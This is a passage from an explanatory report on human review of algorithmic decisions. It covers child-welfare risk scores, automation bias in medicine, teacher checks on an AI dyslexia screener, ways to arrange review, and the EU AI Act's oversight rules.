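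Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues ran a related study on what the hotline staff did about race. They recalculated their original figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), after the county sent them better data.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the score existed | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
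| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff who see the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The racial gap in staff's own decisions barely changed, and they avoided most of the gap that the score alone would have produced, partly by discounting old records. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an account by one of the researchers, quotes a worker who thought a prison term from ten years earlier had nothing to do with the child's current situation. Rittenhouse (2026) studied the same tool with a different method and found that introducing it narrowed racial gaps in investigations and in removals of children from their homes.

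The re-run also reversed the comparison between the score alone and staff who used it. In the original analysis, the score was right 51.0 percent of the time and staff 46.5 percent. With the new data, staff were right 50.4 percent of the time and the score 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their figures can show which is more accurate.

None of this shows whether children were safer. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested that in a randomised trial of a similar score in another American county, covering 4,681 cases. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which families to investigate, and they could look at the score for a random share of families. Among those families, children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent, although the teams investigated no more families than before.

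The teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so they had not simply obeyed the score. Their discussion notes suggest that the score freed them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the score than the score would have done alone. That comparison is weaker than the main result because it relies on modelling, as the law did not allow them to try the score without people.

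### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output and overlook evidence against it. It can lead a teacher to act on a mistaken flag, or to miss a struggling child because the software raised no flag. The second error is harder to guard against because nothing prompts the teacher to look.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead even very experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

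The harm was far smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where people interpreted X-rays before and after they saw the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback would raise accuracy overall if the AI was right more than about a quarter of the time. Students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, so it would have to be right more than about 42 percent of the time to help them. Giving their own answer first may have protected these participants, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

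Giving an answer before seeing the AI's does not entirely prevent the bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate from tissue images, saw the AI's estimate and then gave a final one. They gave their own first estimate only slightly more weight than the AI's, so an expert who first said 30 percent and then saw 50 would typically settle near 40. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not it was better than their own, and moved further under time pressure.

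People seem less prone to automation bias in their own jobs than in laboratory tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own work. Many of the others used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the questions they answered, such as whether a stranger would commit another crime.

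The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work.

The opposite failure is to ignore a system that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. It often starts after people see the system make the same mistake several times. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model scored only 2 points higher than those who could not (76 percent versus 74 percent), even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors.

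It can be hard to tell whether reviewers are using independent judgment or neglecting an AI's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, so the doctors with the chatbot had probably not copied its assessments. They may have weighed the assessments and reached their own view, or may not have read them carefully.

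A score's influence can also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large American county where software could show teams a child-welfare score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, teams that could see the score investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families, mostly in the first months. Seeing the score did not change how often they investigated higher-risk families. Vaithianathan develops such scores, which makes the modest result more credible.

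There is less research on teachers. In *Human or AI?* (2025), teachers saw three scores for each of ten pieces of student design work, one from a teaching assistant, one from an AI and one from a mix of the two, without knowing which was which. More of them preferred the assistant's score for six pieces and the AI's for four. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), a pilot with 20 schoolteachers, the AI's written comments sometimes did not fit its grade, and teachers had to resolve the mismatch. These teachers could see the student's work, but a teacher looking at a dyslexia flag on a dashboard usually sees only the score.

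### Seven hours of listening

*New Mexico's Approved Screener for Early Reading Difficulties*, by Amira Learning, lists "No Scoring or Proctoring" among the screener's advantages and says AI handles both automatically. The company's manual for the state says scores reach the teacher's dashboard within minutes, without human intervention. The manual also calls teachers' power to override the scoring "a crucial safety net".

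A teacher who listened to every child's recording would lose most of the time the software saves. A session lasts about 16 minutes in kindergarten or second grade, so a class of 25 produces 400 minutes of audio, or nearly seven hours, three times a year. Listening only to the four children the software is likely to flag would take about an hour. That is manageable, but the teacher would never hear a child the software should have flagged but didn't.

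Teachers could save time by playing only the passage that each child reads aloud, which would take two to four minutes per child, or 50 to 100 minutes for a whole class. But they would learn little from it about how the child names letters, blends sounds or reads made-up words, and the dyslexia flag depends on several such tasks.

Teachers can replay recordings in a report that covers stories and passages. Most kindergartners do not read a passage, so their reports would contain nothing from the test to check. HMH's *See the Score. Hear the Story* (2026) announced in April that teachers can now also listen to recordings of children who are given an easier passage because they cannot yet read the normal one. This lets teachers judge whether a low result reflects the child's reading or something else.

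Under Albuquerque's 48-hour deletion rule, a teacher might find an hour to listen to the four flagged children, but not seven hours to listen to the whole class. To have teachers listen to more than the flagged children, the district has to keep the audio longer or have teachers sit beside some children during the test.

Amira Learning's *Rescoring Passages in Amira for Students with Articulation Challenges* encourages teachers to fix misscored words and explains that the company pools the corrections to retrain its scoring models. If teachers mostly check children with low scores, the corrections will include many correctly read words that the software marked wrong, but few misread words that it marked correct. A model trained on them could become more lenient and miss more children who need help with reading.

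### Ways to arrange the review

A school can use a teacher's limited time in several ways. The table assumes a class of 25, with four children flagged and 16 minutes to check each child.

| Arrangement | Removes wrong flags | Finds missed children | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the flagged children | Yes | No | 1 hour |
| Check four children close to the threshold | Some | Some | 1 hour |
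| Teacher names children of concern first, then checks disagreements | Yes | Those the teacher suspects | About 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Score two random unflagged children blind | No | Rarely, but shows how many there are across a district | Half an hour |
| Retest when a parent asks | Some | Some | 16 minutes per request |

**Undecided cases.** Software can leave uncertain cases to a person, as Canvas Dx does for more than a third of children. Ko, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Abstention and Threshold Identification for Uncertainty Management in Clinical Decision Tools*, tested this on videos of 1,031 children, 588 of them autistic. People rated each child's behaviour from the video, and a model used the ratings to estimate the probability of autism. When the model had to classify every child, its sensitivity was 66.5 percent and its specificity 71.3 percent. When it could decline up to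 30 percent of cases, these rose to 74.5 and 78.8 percent for the cases it classified.

The model made about 324 errors when it had to classify every child and about 171 when it could leave roughly 309 undecided. It would therefore have misclassified about half of those 309, which is no better than chance, so they are worth a specialist's time. But more than half of the original errors remain among the children the model did classify, and nobody would check those.

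Ko and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same children, which probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. They also used deliberately varied and noisy videos, so a system with better recordings might need to decline fewer cases.

According to Amira Learning's manual, a child whose result falls on the dividing line for dyslexia risk can get an extra set of questions. These reduce random error with little added effort. They would not help a child whose accent Amira's software mishears, because the same software scores the extra questions.

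Before seeing the software's autumn results, a teacher could spend five minutes listing the children who worry them. Suppose the teacher lists five, the software flags four, and two names appear on both lists. That leaves five disagreements to check, including three children the software did not flag. This is the quickest way to look for children the software missed, but it depends on what the teacher notices, and some teachers hesitate to suspect dyslexia in a child who is still learning English.

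Clinics would have to fit human review into a short visit. Duke Autism Center's *Designing an AI-based Autism Screening Tool with Users in Mind* draws on observations of 17 toddler check-ups and interviews with eight clinicians and 20 caregivers about a planned tool that estimates the likelihood of autism from medical records. Both groups wanted a clear result with advice on what to do next, in time to discuss it during the visit. A doctor could still write down a first impression before opening the result. The study collected people's preferences, so it cannot show whether they would catch the tool's errors.

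Showing the reasons for a score is a less dependable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more.

In blind second scoring, a teacher scores a random sample of children without seeing the software's results. If the software's scores were ten points too low for some group and teachers could see them, the pathology experiment suggests that the teachers' own scores would be about five points too low, so the check would reveal only about half of the error. In a district with 500 classes, choosing two unflagged children per class would give a sample of 1,000. That sample could also show how many children the software misses, but only if each child gets a full reading assessment, because scoring the same test again would catch only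 the software's mishearings.

Amira Learning's manual lists three valid reasons to repeat a test: someone helped the child, the child did not get a required accommodation, or another child took the test by mistake. A parent's doubt about the result is not on the list, but elsewhere the manual says teachers may choose to assign another full test to verify an unexpected result.

A right to a retest would be most useful if a teacher gave the test and if the right also covered "low risk" results, since the parents of a child the AI missed have the most to gain. It would still favour parents who know how to ask, so it works better alongside the other arrangements than in place of them.

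Retesting can also hide children who need help if only the higher score counts. In its own data, New Mexico's education department counts a child's first result in autumn but the highest in winter and spring, according to Amira Learning. First-graders' scores vary enough between tests taken two weeks apart that keeping the higher of two would raise a child's score by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, even if the child's reading had not changed.

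### When the law requires a person

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. The requirement then makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor blame the front-line worker when something goes wrong. If Amira missed a child with dyslexia, for example, the company could point out that the teacher had the power to override it.

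Green proposes that before an agency adopts a tool, it should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and the public should have a chance to review both.

The hotline research is the strongest evidence against Green's pessimism about human reviewers. Staff in Allegheny County corrected some wrong scores, and children in the randomised trial had fewer injuries when teams could consult a score and overrule it. But those teams had information that the software lacked, colleagues to argue with and a duty to decide every case, whereas Wisconsin's schools received dropout scores without any guidelines for acting on them. Success at the hotlines is therefore poor evidence that review works in schools, which supports Green's demand that each agency test its own arrangement.

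A second objection is that a wrongly flagged child needs someone who can remove the flag, whether or not reviewers catch most errors. Green's proposal allows for this. He objects to treating oversight as proof of safety, but he would not hand decisions over to software. The more practical difficulty is that a small district cannot afford to run a trial of its reviewers, so a state or the vendor would have to do it.

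The EU's AI Act takes the approach that Green criticises, but its requirements are stricter than most. Its rules for high-risk systems would probably cover a European version of Amira. Article 14 requires the company to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse a result. Under Article 26, a school that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

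"Support" could be read to include time, but the Act sets no minimum. It also does not require a school to measure how many errors its reviewers catch or to tell them later which flags were right. A school could comply by training a teacher and providing an override button, even if the teacher never used it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for education until 2 December 2027.
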